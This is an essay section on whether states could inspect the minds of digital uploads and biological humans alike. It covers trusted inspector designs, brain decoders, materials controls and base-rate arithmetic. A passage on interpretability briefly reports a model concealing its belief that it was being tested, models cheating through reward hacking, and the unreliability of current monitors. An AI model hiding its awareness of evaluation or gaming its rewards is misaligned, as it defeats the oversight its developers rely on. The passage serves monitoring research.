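Bostrom and Shulman propose that a digital mind enter a private computer with full access, report only whether criminal activity is taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so the machine's owner, the upload and the police could all check how it worked. A human official could not credibly promise the same. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that humans "cannot verifiably forget", and that a program could also keep a hidden copy unless technology prevents it.

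*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest present-day design. In one example, a landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the premises, without watching the tenant all day. The two sides agree on an AI model, an instruction to answer yes only if the space is severely damaged, and a filter that blocks every output except yes and no. The model examines the camera footage at the end of the day, and both sides are told only if the answer is yes. The model cannot store anything from one day to the next. Shumailov and colleagues say that engineers can so far achieve these properties only in part, and that the guarantees are "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography, because ordinary language is too imprecise for a proof. A brain monitor instructed to report anyone "preparing a crime"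 would have the same problem, since that phrase is no more precise than "severely damaged".

The landlord and the tenant both agreed to the arrangement, as would the inventor and the buyer in *NDAI Agreements* (2025). It proposes that the two send AI agents into secure hardware, where the agents can discuss a secret and release only their final decisions. The upload would need better evidence that the inspector was honest, because she could not opt out the way a buyer who distrusts the hardware can.

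Some of that evidence could come from a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains that such an environment should hide a running program's internal state from everyone, including the machine's owner, and that some versions can supply evidence of which program they have loaded. The upload would need to check the inspector's underlying model, any later adjustments to that model and the tools it uses, as well as its code, because an AI agent's behaviour depends on all of these, as *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) points out.

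The hardware can also leak information. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that exploit the timing of a chip's operations or its pattern of memory use. *MemTrust* (2026) warns that a change in a file's size can reveal information about the data to a cloud company, so even deletion can leak. If the inspector took notes on suspicious thoughts and erased them at the end, the amount it erased might show how much it had found.

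Publishing the inspector would help plotters as well as the public. Shumailov and colleagues note that attackers can work offline to find inputs that fool an open model. An upload could rehearse against her own copy of the inspector until it missed her plot. Keeping the inspector secret would make this harder, but outsiders could no longer check it fully. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal needs an inspector that is both open and hard to fool, and it is not clear that one can be both.

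Somebody also has to write the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with "treaty bots", AIs that enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. They suggest that the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled party inspect it, which makes a hidden trap less likely. Biological humans might likewise write the inspector and digital persons check it, as long as humans could still write one that was good enough.

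If the inspector worked, no official would ever read the upload's fantasies, and there would be no file for anyone to steal or use for blackmail. But the police would have an accusation without evidence. This hardly matters for a rescue, because officers who hear that someone is holding a mind captive can open the machine and ask the captive. If the alarm was about a plot, the upload could not contest a bare "yes", and a court could not review it. If officials then read her mind to find out more, she would lose all the privacy the inspector was meant to protect, even if the alarm was false. A better rule would let an alarm justify only a search for weapons, orders and accomplices, although that might turn up nothing if the plot was still entirely in her head.

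### A counterpart for the brain

An inspector can't enter Ruth's skull, so a device that she wore or had implanted would have to take the inspector's place, and it would have to be there nearly all the time. An inspector could visit the upload's server just once a month, because it stores the upload's memories and plans even when the upload isn't thinking about them. A sensor that records brain activity would miss any plan that Ruth wasn't thinking about at that moment.

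Suppose a decoder could distinguish a plan from a daydream. The device would have to run it on a sealed chip, overwrite the recording within seconds and send out only an alarm. If no alarm came, Ruth might be innocent or might have taken the device off, so it would also need to send a regular signal confirming that it was working and that she was wearing it. These signals would have to be identical in length and evenly spaced, or they could reveal when she was agitated or asleep. The device would need updates to correct its faults, and anyone who could send an update could change what set off the alarm. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each update would reduce that danger but delay urgent repairs.

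*AgenTEE* (2026), a system for running confidential AI agents on personal devices, assumes that users trust the device they own. Ruth would have little reason to trust a device that the state made her wear, and the state would not trust her with it, because she could take it apart at home. Shumailov and colleagues imagine X-raying a machine to compare it with its blueprints and shutting it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A laboratory might do that for one inspector, but it would be hard to X-ray a device on every head, and a device in such a cage could not send an alarm.

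If all of this worked, officials would learn equally little about both women. Their burdens would still differ, because the upload's inspector would examine her memories as well as her current thoughts, while Ruth would have to carry her inspector around.

### Whether a machine's reading is an intrusion

Defenders of these designs can argue that nobody loses privacy if no human learns what Ruth or the upload is thinking. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, defended computer searches of intercepted messages in 2005 partly by arguing that a computer is not sentient. Garfinkel adds that software can act as a screen between private data and officials, and that it is less prone to some human abuses. He says staff at the US National Security Agency looked up their partners and exes often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt".

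US courts have accepted a similar argument about sniffer dogs. According to Garfinkel, the Supreme Court has traditionally held that a sniff is not a "search" if the dog can reveal only unlawful activity, does so accurately enough and is not trespassing. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband. That reasoning does not extend to minds, because even a murderous thought, unlike contraband, is usually legal. A dog also sniffs the air around a bag, whereas the monitor would be on or in Ruth's head and the inspector would be inside the upload's mind.

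Posner's reason also fails for Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, which is itself a digital mind. If it understands people well enough to recognize a plot, it may be a person, and then a person has read the upload's thoughts even though no human has. Replying that a reader on a computer doesn't count means giving up the equal standing of digital persons, which is what made the comparison between Ruth and the upload matter. Making the inspector forget doesn't undo the reading, just as a doctor who reads the wrong patient's file has still read it even if she remembers nothing the next day. A society that used such inspectors would also have to ask whether erasing their memories wronged them.

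Bostrom and Shulman's remark that an AI might violate privacy "merely by thinking" supports the same conclusion. If inferring somebody's thoughts from public behaviour can be an intrusion, then reading them directly, and more reliably, seems to be one too. The two proposals are not strictly inconsistent, because Bostrom and Shulman claim only that no legitimately private information would leak to the outside world. There could still be an intrusion inside the machine, though its purpose might justify it.

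A simple program with no mind of its own could check thoughts without a second person reading them, but a person must still define what triggers the alarm. With a small change, a definition that covers intending to kill could cover hating the government. Whoever writes the definition decides which of Ruth's thoughts will bring the police to her door, without ever having to see them. Garfinkel suggests that public debate could set the threshold for suspicion, and that cryptographic proofs could show that an agency was using the approved software. Such proofs would not show that the definition was fair, and he acknowledges that such surveillance would help to enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones.

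The claim that machine reading is harmless is therefore only partly right. A machine that deletes everything it reads and reports only the answer to one question would prevent gossip, blackmail and much of the embarrassment that surveillance causes. But if Reiman is right that privacy is a way of acknowledging that a person's mind belongs to her, a state that installs the machine without her consent wrongs her even if it never flags her.

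### Guarding materials instead of minds

Most people who want to commit mass murder need materials or equipment to do it. Bostrom suggests that a state could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA to order. The provider could check both the customer and the requested genetic sequence before supplying the DNA. He also suggests tracking other key materials and equipment, and screening and monitoring laboratory staff.

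Suspects could face tighter limits. Bostrom imagines that a frightened state might imprison anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He notes that a milder policy would only bar these people from the necessary equipment and materials. About 99 in 100 of those near the threshold would be innocent, but losing access to a DNA supplier is easier to reverse than prison and much easier to bear.

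These controls expose what researchers order and do at work, which may include valuable secrets, but not anyone's thoughts. Structured transparency could help protect those secrets. It would probably work better here than on minds, because nobody has a description of a murderous intention as exact as a DNA sequence. A provider could use multiparty computation to compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences without seeing the order or publishing the list.

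Control of materials also comes closest to treating Ruth and the upload alike. Neither can make a virus just by thinking, and both would have to order from the same providers, though the upload would need a robot or a human accomplice to handle the delivery. The upload could also make a thousand copies of herself that each order a harmless-looking fragment, so providers would need an extra rule requiring them to check the copies' orders together.

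Controlling materials would protect biological humans and digital persons less equally than it would restrict them. Guarding biological viruses and explosives mainly protects bodies, but someone could kill digital persons using only code. Bostrom and Shulman warn that in a mostly digital society, breaches of computer security could let attackers commit mass murder or alter people's minds.

These controls cannot prevent mind crime, because an AI needs no laboratory or supplies to torment a conscious being inside its own thoughts. A state could treat computing power as the dangerous material and register every machine large enough to hold a second mind. Inspectors would then know where mind crime was possible, but a machine torturing someone might look from outside just like one designing aircraft. Somebody or something would have to look inside to find the victim. The same is true when an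 owner locks an upload in a private server.

Bostrom thinks restricting access works well against some dangers but not others. It fails when the ingredients are already everywhere by the time someone discovers the danger, as in "easy nukes", or when too many parts of the economy need them. Even the controls on dangerous pathogens, which became more important after the anthrax attacks of 2001, have gaps. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so an attacker can look for a country with lax ones, and the rules still focus on samples of organisms although information and technology increasingly matter more. Controls may also protect people for only a few years, until a technique that once required a specialist becomes easy. Bostrom still considers such partial measures a prudent place to start.

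These controls would also miss a virologist who passed every check and later decided to commit murder, but closing that gap would require monitoring only the minds of people with access to the virus. Bostrom mentions a similar limit for his cameras, with only "individuals of heightened concern" wearing the freedom tag. Ruth, who works elsewhere, would be exempt, while an upload who operated the laboratory's robots would be inspected in the same way as the human virologists.

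## Whether a living brain can be read as a digital mind can

To inspect a human virologist the way they could inspect an upload who runs the laboratory's robots, officials would need an instrument that reads a living brain about as well as they can read a server. No such instrument exists, and how far current ones fall short depends on what officials are looking for. Researchers can already turn the words a person is trying to say into text, but nobody has decoded a long-term plan from someone's brain activity.

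### What an inspector gets from a server

The upload's mind consists of numbers in a computer's memory, which give the activity of each simulated neuron and the strength of each connection. An official who controls the server can copy all these numbers exactly. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses, so at one byte per synapse, a snapshot of the upload would fill about 100 terabytes, or a few large hard drives.

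The official can also pause and replay the upload's thinking. If he notices an odd pattern in her activity shortly after two o'clock, he can pause her, load the state he saved at two and run it again. The replay will match the original if the computer also logged everything she saw and heard and any random numbers it used. He can then delete one memory and see whether the pattern disappears. He could also start a copy, ask it what it is planning, reset it if he thinks it is lying, and ask again in different words. But the copy would be a person, and copying people against their will to interrogate them is close to the hidden cruelty that Bostrom and Shulman want inspections to prevent.

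An inspector can get none of this from Ruth. Her neurons' activity at two o'clock is lost unless a device recorded it, and her brain will never be in exactly that state again. Her memories leave lasting traces in her synapses, but mapping those still requires slicing up a dead brain. A server also keeps no history unless someone saves the snapshots, but saving them is easy.

### Complete data without an explanation

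Even with a full copy of the upload's state, the official still has to interpret it to learn what the upload is thinking. The best evidence on how hard this is comes from today's AI models, because their developers can pause, copy and replay them and read every number inside them. These models are only a stand-in for digital persons, since an upload would have the structure of a human brain, and a person built as an AI might resemble neither an upload nor a current model.

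Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, once described the goal of this research as something like an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of an AI model. Two leading teams have since turned to more modest goals, after a complete account of a model's mechanisms proved difficult to achieve. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

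Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe a set of the model's internal numbers in words, and the other learns to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry a lot of information about them. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In another test, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned did better with the method than without it.

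However, the training does not explicitly reward a description for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and check their findings with other techniques. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

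Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata's company, Goodfire, also reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal appears when AI models cheat on their tasks, and simple detectors can pick it up in real time. These results are encouraging for an inspector who knows what to look for, but an official still could not tell from a list of what each neuron responds to whether the whole system was planning a murder.

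Nobody knows how well any of this would work on an upload, whose neurons did not develop to produce text. Copying the autoencoder design exactly would mean retraining two copies of the upload to serve as instruments, which she might well consider worse than the search. An official would still have a great advantage over anyone trying to read Ruth, because he could record every simulated neuron without noise and repeat each experiment from the same starting point. If he ran the upload a thousand times faster, he could collect a thousand hours of training data in one hour.

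### Sensors inside and outside the skull

An official could learn about Ruth's thoughts only through a sensor, and every existing kind misses most of what her brain is doing. Surgeons can implant electrodes in the brain that detect when individual neurons fire, to within about a thousandth of a second. But each electrode detects only the neurons right next to it. One of the best speech implants has 256 electrodes, or one for every 336 million neurons in the brain.

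Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The equipment is cheap and portable, but the skull blurs the signal. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, which the skull distorts much less. These fields are so weak that the scanner needs a shielded room, and some metal objects can still interfere with it. In one experiment, researchers had to replace a keyboard's springs with silver ones and excluded a volunteer because of a piece of metal.

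Functional MRI records changes in blood flow, which rises in parts of the brain that have been active. It can locate activity anywhere in the brain to within a few millimetres, but blood flow peaks about five seconds after the neurons fire. People speak about 160 words a minute in conversation, so the traces of a dozen or more words overlap in each image.

An official might use these sensors to look for Ruth's attempted speech or movements, inner speech, memories or long-term intentions. There is strong evidence that sensors can detect attempted speech and movement, but much weaker evidence that they can detect the rest.

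### Reading what people type

Researchers train a decoder on recordings of brain activity for which they already know the correct output. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Brain2Qwerty, a decoder built at Meta, was trained. The researchers recorded 35 skilled typists in Spain with MEG, EEG or both, in sessions of about an hour. The volunteers read a sentence one word at a time, waited a second and a half, and typed it from memory without seeing what they typed.

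For each keystroke, the researchers took half a second of brain data, starting a fifth of a second before the key press. A neural network learned to predict which of 29 kinds of key the person had meant to press. A second network revised the predictions using the rest of the sentence, and a language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia then corrected the spelling. The researchers multiplied the language model's score by five before adding it to the score from the brain data. They tested the system on sentences excluded from its training.

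In that first version of the paper, the decoder got 32 per cent of characters wrong with MEG and 67 per cent with EEG. The MEG error rate ranged from 19 per cent for the easiest volunteer to decode to 45 per cent for the hardest. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026 lowered the overall error rates to 29 per cent with MEG and 65 per cent with EEG. In one trial, a volunteer trying to type "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" (the benefit outweighs the risks) produced "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and the decoder recovered the intended sentence perfectly.

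Because Brain2Qwerty received a separate slice of data for each keystroke, it might have learned to recognize letters from typing rhythm. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested this by replacing the MEG signals with artificial ones that kept the same timing. Accuracy, averaged across characters, fell from 34.9 to 6.8 per cent, close to the 3.45 per cent expected from chance, so Brain2Qwerty does read brain activity.

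The decoder seems to read mostly activity related to finger movements. When it chose a wrong letter, that letter tended to be close to the right one on the keyboard, which suggests that it was detecting where the finger was going. *From Thought to Action* (2025), a companion study of the same volunteers, found that the brain also represents the context, the word and the syllable before someone types each word. An official could not use this finding to read Ruth's plans, because it concerns a sentence that the experimenter has supplied and the person is just about to type.

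Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a second version on nine volunteers in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*. Each volunteer typed for ten hours in the MEG scanner, and together they produced about 22,000 sentences. The new decoder no longer needs the timing of each key press. It got 61 per cent of words right on average and 78 per cent for the best volunteer. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls it "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but the news site The Decoder reports that it cannot yet be used in real time.

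A large language model turns the second version's noisy output into fluent sentences, but those sentences can have the wrong meaning. For the volunteer whose brain was hardest to read, the target sentence was "cars are not allowed on this road", and the decoder produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Adding the language model reduced word errors from 55 to 39 per cent but raised character errors from 28 to 31 per cent. An official reading the output could not tell from its fluency which sentences came from the brain. Text descriptions of AI models have the same weakness, but an inspector can check them by rerunning the model.

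Meta compares its 61 per cent with 8 per cent for other non-invasive methods. This makes the advance look larger than it is, because the 8 per cent seems to come from a different task. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, used functional MRI to recover the gist of stories people heard. Their decoder got 92 to 94 per cent of the words wrong, but it was meant to capture the meaning, often in different words. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which sets tasks for researchers who decode speech, treats typing as a separate problem, since patients who cannot move their fingers have no clear way to use a typing decoder.

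Speech that people only hear is still hard to decode from outside the skull. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) gives the best reported word error rate for whole sentences as 88 per cent. In November 2026, *Technical Report — MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) presented a system that is told when each word began and ranks 50 candidates for it. The right word was in the top ten 64 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Some of the improvement came from a better rule for choosing words from the same brain features, so existing recordings contain information that earlier decoders missed.

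### Implants and inner speech

Implants do much better. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded the attempted speech of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Their decoder got 23.8 per cent of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, reported on a man with ALS who had 256 electrodes in a part of the brain that controls speech. After 30 minutes of training data, the decoder was 99.6 per cent accurate with a 50-word vocabulary. After another 1.4 hours of training data, it was 90.2 per cent accurate with a 125,000-word vocabulary. It later reached 97.5 per cent and stayed there for more than eight months after surgery.

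Attempted typing can also be decoded from brain activity. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes two people with paralysis who received implanted electrodes and tried to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard. The decoder needed as few as 30 sentences of calibration. According to *The Decoder*, implanted typing systems have a word error rate below 2 per cent.

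In all these studies, people were trying to communicate. Inner speech is closer to what an inspector would want, because Ruth might rehearse a threat in her head without trying to say it. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats inner speech separately from spoken and heard language and notes that it is difficult to test. Experimenters have to know which words a volunteer is thinking, so they usually show a cue, but the decoder may then pick up the brain's response to the cue instead.

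In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* (2024), Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues asked two people with brain implants to say one of eight words silently. A decoder identified the right word 79 per cent of the time for one person and 23 per cent for the other, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues used electrodes in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, to decode sentences that four people imagined saying. The best accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words was 74 per cent.

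Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that nobody had told the volunteers to produce. When the volunteers silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder could pick up the numbers. This is the strongest evidence so far that an implant can read private thought, but the task made the content easy to predict. When people thought more freely, the decoded text made little sense. The researchers also built a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user imagined an unusual password, which the system recognized more than 98 per cent of the time. This safeguard could protect patients, but it wouldn't protect Ruth, because a state that wanted to monitor her would leave it out.

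Even perfect decoding of inner speech would miss much of what goes through people's minds. Many people think partly in images or feelings, and some report having little inner speech. Ruth might picture the coffee cup and her former employer's face without putting anything into words.

### Memories and plans

Mind captioning is the nearest anyone has come to reading memories. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* explains that the technique uses MRI to write sentences describing what a person is seeing or picturing. Volunteers watched short videos, and when they later deliberately recalled them, the decoder could describe some of the scenes. A memory that Ruth isn't thinking about exists mainly as a pattern of connections between neurons, which a sensor that records activity does not reveal.

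Long-term intentions raise the same problem, since Ruth can have a plan without thinking about it. *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007), by John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues, came closest to detecting a hidden intention. Volunteers secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers that would appear several seconds later. From MRI scans of the waiting period, a decoder identified the choice with up to 71 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The volunteers had only two options and kept the intention in mind for a few seconds. Nobody has shown that a decoder can discover an unknown plan that someone has had for weeks.

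*Mental privacy*, a 2025 article by Szoszkiewicz and Yuste calling for legal protection of brain data, describes experiments that decode movements, speech, images, emotions and attention. None of them identifies what a person plans to do next month, although the article states that brain imaging already enables "effective decoding" of "psychological intent". Ruth's privacy is therefore currently safest for her plans, which matter most to the security case.

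An official could search all the upload's connections for traces of an inactive plan, or run a copy in situations that would activate the plan. The experiment with the deliberately misaligned AI was a simple version of this, since investigators had to find a lasting tendency in a system they could test repeatedly.

### Eight billion brains

Current decoders depend on the cooperation of the person whose brain they read. To monitor everyone, a state would first have to persuade or compel some 8.3 billion people to produce training data. The table multiplies the amounts of data used in four studies by the world's population.

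| Method | Training data per person | Total for 8.3 billion people | What the decoder achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant (Card and colleagues) | about 2 hours | 16 billion hours | 90% of words in attempted speech |
| MEG (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 hours | 83 billion hours | 61% of words typed |
| Functional MRI (Tang and colleagues) | 16 hours | 133 billion hours | the gist of stories people heard |
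| EEG (reported by Szoszkiewicz and Yuste) | 175 hours | 1.5 trillion hours | almost half of 512 spoken phrases |

These estimates are for decoding language and don't show how much data a decoder of intentions would need. Decoders would also need some retraining as sensors moved and people's brains changed.

A MEG scanner costs about $2 million, according to Gadget Review's *Meta's New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy*. Recording ten hours of brain activity from everyone within a decade would take about 950,000 scanners running day and night, costing $1.9 trillion. That is expensive but conceivable if people were frightened enough. Monitoring everyone continuously would require one scanner per person, which would cost nearly 140 years of the world's current economic output, and everyone would have to stay in a shielded room.

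Better sensors could change this. Zhang and colleagues hope to use portable MEG sensors that work at room temperature, and tests showed that half as many sensors performed nearly as well. If a wearable version cost $1,000, equipping everybody would cost about 7 per cent of one year's world output, or about seven times what Bostrom supposed cameras might cost each year. EEG headsets are already cheaper, but *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025), a study of 723 people, found that EEG was harder to decode than MEG.

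Implants would require surgery on the whole population. The world has roughly 50,000 neurosurgeons. If each did nothing but put in two implants every working day, they would complete about 25 million operations a year. Reaching everyone now alive would take more than three centuries, and they would never catch up with the roughly 130 million babies born each year. Surgical robots might make up for the shortage of surgeons, but the operation can cause bleeding and infection. If it seriously harmed one person in a hundred, it would injure 83 million people, and the policy would be justified on security grounds only if reading brains prevented more harm than that.

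The amount of training data needed could fall sharply if a decoder trained on some people worked on others. This was one of the tasks in the PNPL competition in 2026. More data from each person also helps. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so going from ten hours to 20 should help about as much as going from 20 to 40. They saw no sign yet of accuracy leveling off. But software can only extract information that a sensor has recorded, and nobody knows whether a signal from outside the skull contains enough to distinguish a plan from a daydream.

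Ruth's upload might eventually make her own brain easier to read. Researchers could calculate what a MEG scanner would record from the upload's neurons and use the results to train a decoder for Ruth's brain. The upload could supply thousands of hours of examples without Ruth typing a word. The decoder would probably become less accurate as the two women's lives diverged, but at first it could let officials read Ruth's brain more accurately than almost anyone else's. People who had never been copied would not face this risk.

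### A test for both women

If officials may check only whether someone is preparing a mass killing, equal reading requires a scanner that can detect this as accurately in a brain as on a server. The scanner does not have to recover everything in Ruth's brain.

Researchers could test this with harmless plans. They would let volunteers decide privately whether to carry out some unusual action a month later, and ask others to imagine the same action without intending to do it. Everyone would wear the sensor during ordinary life, with nothing prompting them to think about the plan. The decoder would have to identify those who later acted, without being trained on their data. It would also have to do better than software that used only data on the volunteers' behaviour, because otherwise cameras would be enough. As in the check on Brain2Qwerty, its advantage should disappear when the researchers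 replace the brain signals with artificial ones.

Digital persons who volunteered would then take the same test, with an inspector that could report only the same one-word answer. An upload and the person she came from would make the best comparison, since they would start with the same memories and habits. Biological humans could be read as well as digital persons, at least on that question, if the decoder missed about as many real plans as the inspector did and mistook about as many fantasies for plans.

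## Whether reading thoughts would stop the dangerous few

A decoder could pass that test and still be a poor defence against mass murder. Researchers can arrange for half the volunteers in a trial to have a plan, but almost nobody in the world is planning a massacre. Even if the detector were very accurate, most of the people it flagged would be innocent.

### Eight thousand plotters among eight billion people

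Bostrom's figure for the apocalyptic residual is one in a million, which gives 8,000 plotters among about 8 billion people. In this example, everyone wears a scanner that recognizes 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people.

The scanner finds 7,920 plotters and misses 80. It also flags one in a thousand of everyone else, which is about 8 million people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for each plotter it finds.

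Bostrom predicts, without recommending it, that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support "incarcerating a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". To achieve even that ratio, the scanner could flag at most 792,000 innocent people, a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. In *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2012), the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an essay that starts from the error rate and reaches nearly the same ratio. If one person in a million was a terrorist, a system that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would falsely accuse 99 people for every terrorist it found.

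These figures are for a single check, but a brain monitor would check repeatedly. If it tested everyone daily with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and its errors were independent, an innocent person would have about a 69 per cent chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of getting through a year without a false alarm. The other 31 per cent, nearly 2.5 billion people, would be wrongly flagged at least once. Limiting false alarms to a hundred innocent people per plotter over a year would require each daily check to wrongly flag only about one person in 3.7 million.

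A scanner's errors would probably be correlated. If it reacts to something lasting, such as an unusual brain or a gruesome job, it will flag many of the same people every day. Fewer people would then face suspicion than if errors were independent, but those who did could never clear themselves by retaking the test. Among digital persons, errors could be almost perfectly correlated. An inspector that mistook one upload's fantasy for a plot would probably make the same mistake about a thousand recent copies of her, and it could also miss a real plot in all of them.

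### Checking the alarms

A second test could remove many of the false alarms. The table assumes a follow-up that correctly flags 99 per cent of the plotters who take it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent people. In the last row, half the innocent people have a lasting trait that causes both tests to flag them wrongly.

| Screening | Plotters found | Plotters missed | Innocents flagged | Innocents per plotter found |
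|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 0.1% false positives | 7,920 | 80 | 8 million | 1,010 |
| One test, 0.01% false positives | 7,920 | 80 | 800,000 | 101 |
| One test at 0.1%, then an independent check | 7,841 | 159 | 80,000 | 10 |
| One test at 0.1%, then a check that shares half its false alarms | 7,841 | 159 | 4 million | 515 |

An independent check reduces the number of wrongly accused people a hundredfold, but it also lets another 79 plotters go. A check that relies on the same brain signals as the scanner would help much less.

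Bostrom sketches a way to follow up on alarms from his cameras. Software sends an anonymized video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it if at least ten of them think it needs investigating. With 8 million alarms a day, the average person would have to review a stranger's video every ten days. Reviewers could see in a video whether somebody was assembling a bomb, but they couldn't interpret a raw brain recording. They would have to rely on the decoder's summary, even though their task would be to check whether the decoder was reliable.

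How much 80 misses matter depends on the weapon. Eighty ruined cities would be the worst disaster in history, though perhaps not the end of civilization. But Bostrom also describes "moderately easy bio-doom", in which a semi-skilled team of five could spend a year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, so one missed group would be enough. The scanner would have an even chance of catching all 8,000 plotters only if it missed no more than about one in 11,500. Stopping 99 per cent of plotters would remove only between a third and two-thirds of the risk, by the arithmetic behind Bostrom's estimate for halving the residual.

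The false alarms are a stronger argument against imprisoning people than against screening them. A reader replying to Schneier's post pointed out that the right comparison is with having no test at all. Someone the scanner flags is about a thousand times more likely than a random person to be a plotter, which is useful if the police only take a closer look. If each of the eight million false alarms took one day from an innocent person, the total would be about 22,000 years, a small loss compared with saving thousands of cities. In a world without easy nukes, however, innocent people would lose just as much time, and the screening would save almost nobody because the plotters it found would have no means of destroying a city.

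### Tests that governments have tried

The closest precedent is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy used it to look for spies at its laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 per cent of the time. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch eight spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they raise it until only 39 loyal employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass.

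Spies are a thousand times as common in this example as plotters are in Bostrom's. Applied to 8 billion people, the lower threshold would flag about 1.3 billion innocent people and miss 1,600 plotters. The higher threshold would flag 31 million innocent people and miss 6,400 plotters.

Even an index of 0.90 is generous, since the median in the laboratory data was 0.86, according to the National Research Council. All 57 studies the council used to measure accuracy asked about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" is a much clearer question than whether someone has ever betrayed a secret or might do so later. The council noted that doctors can use imperfect screening tests when a more accurate test can check the positives, but the polygraph had no such follow-up. It concluded that a failed polygraph should lead only to a detailed investigation. The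 Department of Energy later cut the number of employees subject to screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

The council did think that polygraphs might deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, because people believe they work. Universal brain monitoring might deter some attackers in the same way. Even some of the apocalyptic residual might give up if they expected to fail.

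The Department of Homeland Security tried to detect harmful intentions directly. Its Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) used sensors to measure people's heart rate, breathing, skin temperature and pupils as they walked past. Solomon's *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'* describes a 2008 test that gave each of 140 paid volunteers one of three roles. Some were to smuggle a "disruptive device" past the sensors, some had harmful intent but no device, and some had no harmful intent. A spokesman reported 78 per cent accuracy at detecting "malintent" and 80 per cent at detecting deception. If the 78 per cent figure meant that FAST misjudged 22 per cent of innocent people, screening everyone in the world would flag about 1.8 billion innocent people.

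The volunteers were acting, and someone paid to carry a fake device past a sensor may feel very little of what a real attacker feels. In *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S.* (2011), Weinberger quotes the psychologist Tom Ormerod, who says that even giving a fingerprint at immigration raises most legitimate travellers' heart rates. Weinberger also gives a lower figure of around 70 per cent for the laboratory tests. According to EPIC, an American privacy group that sued for documents about the programme, the department also tried FAST on the public in 2011 but refused to release the results.

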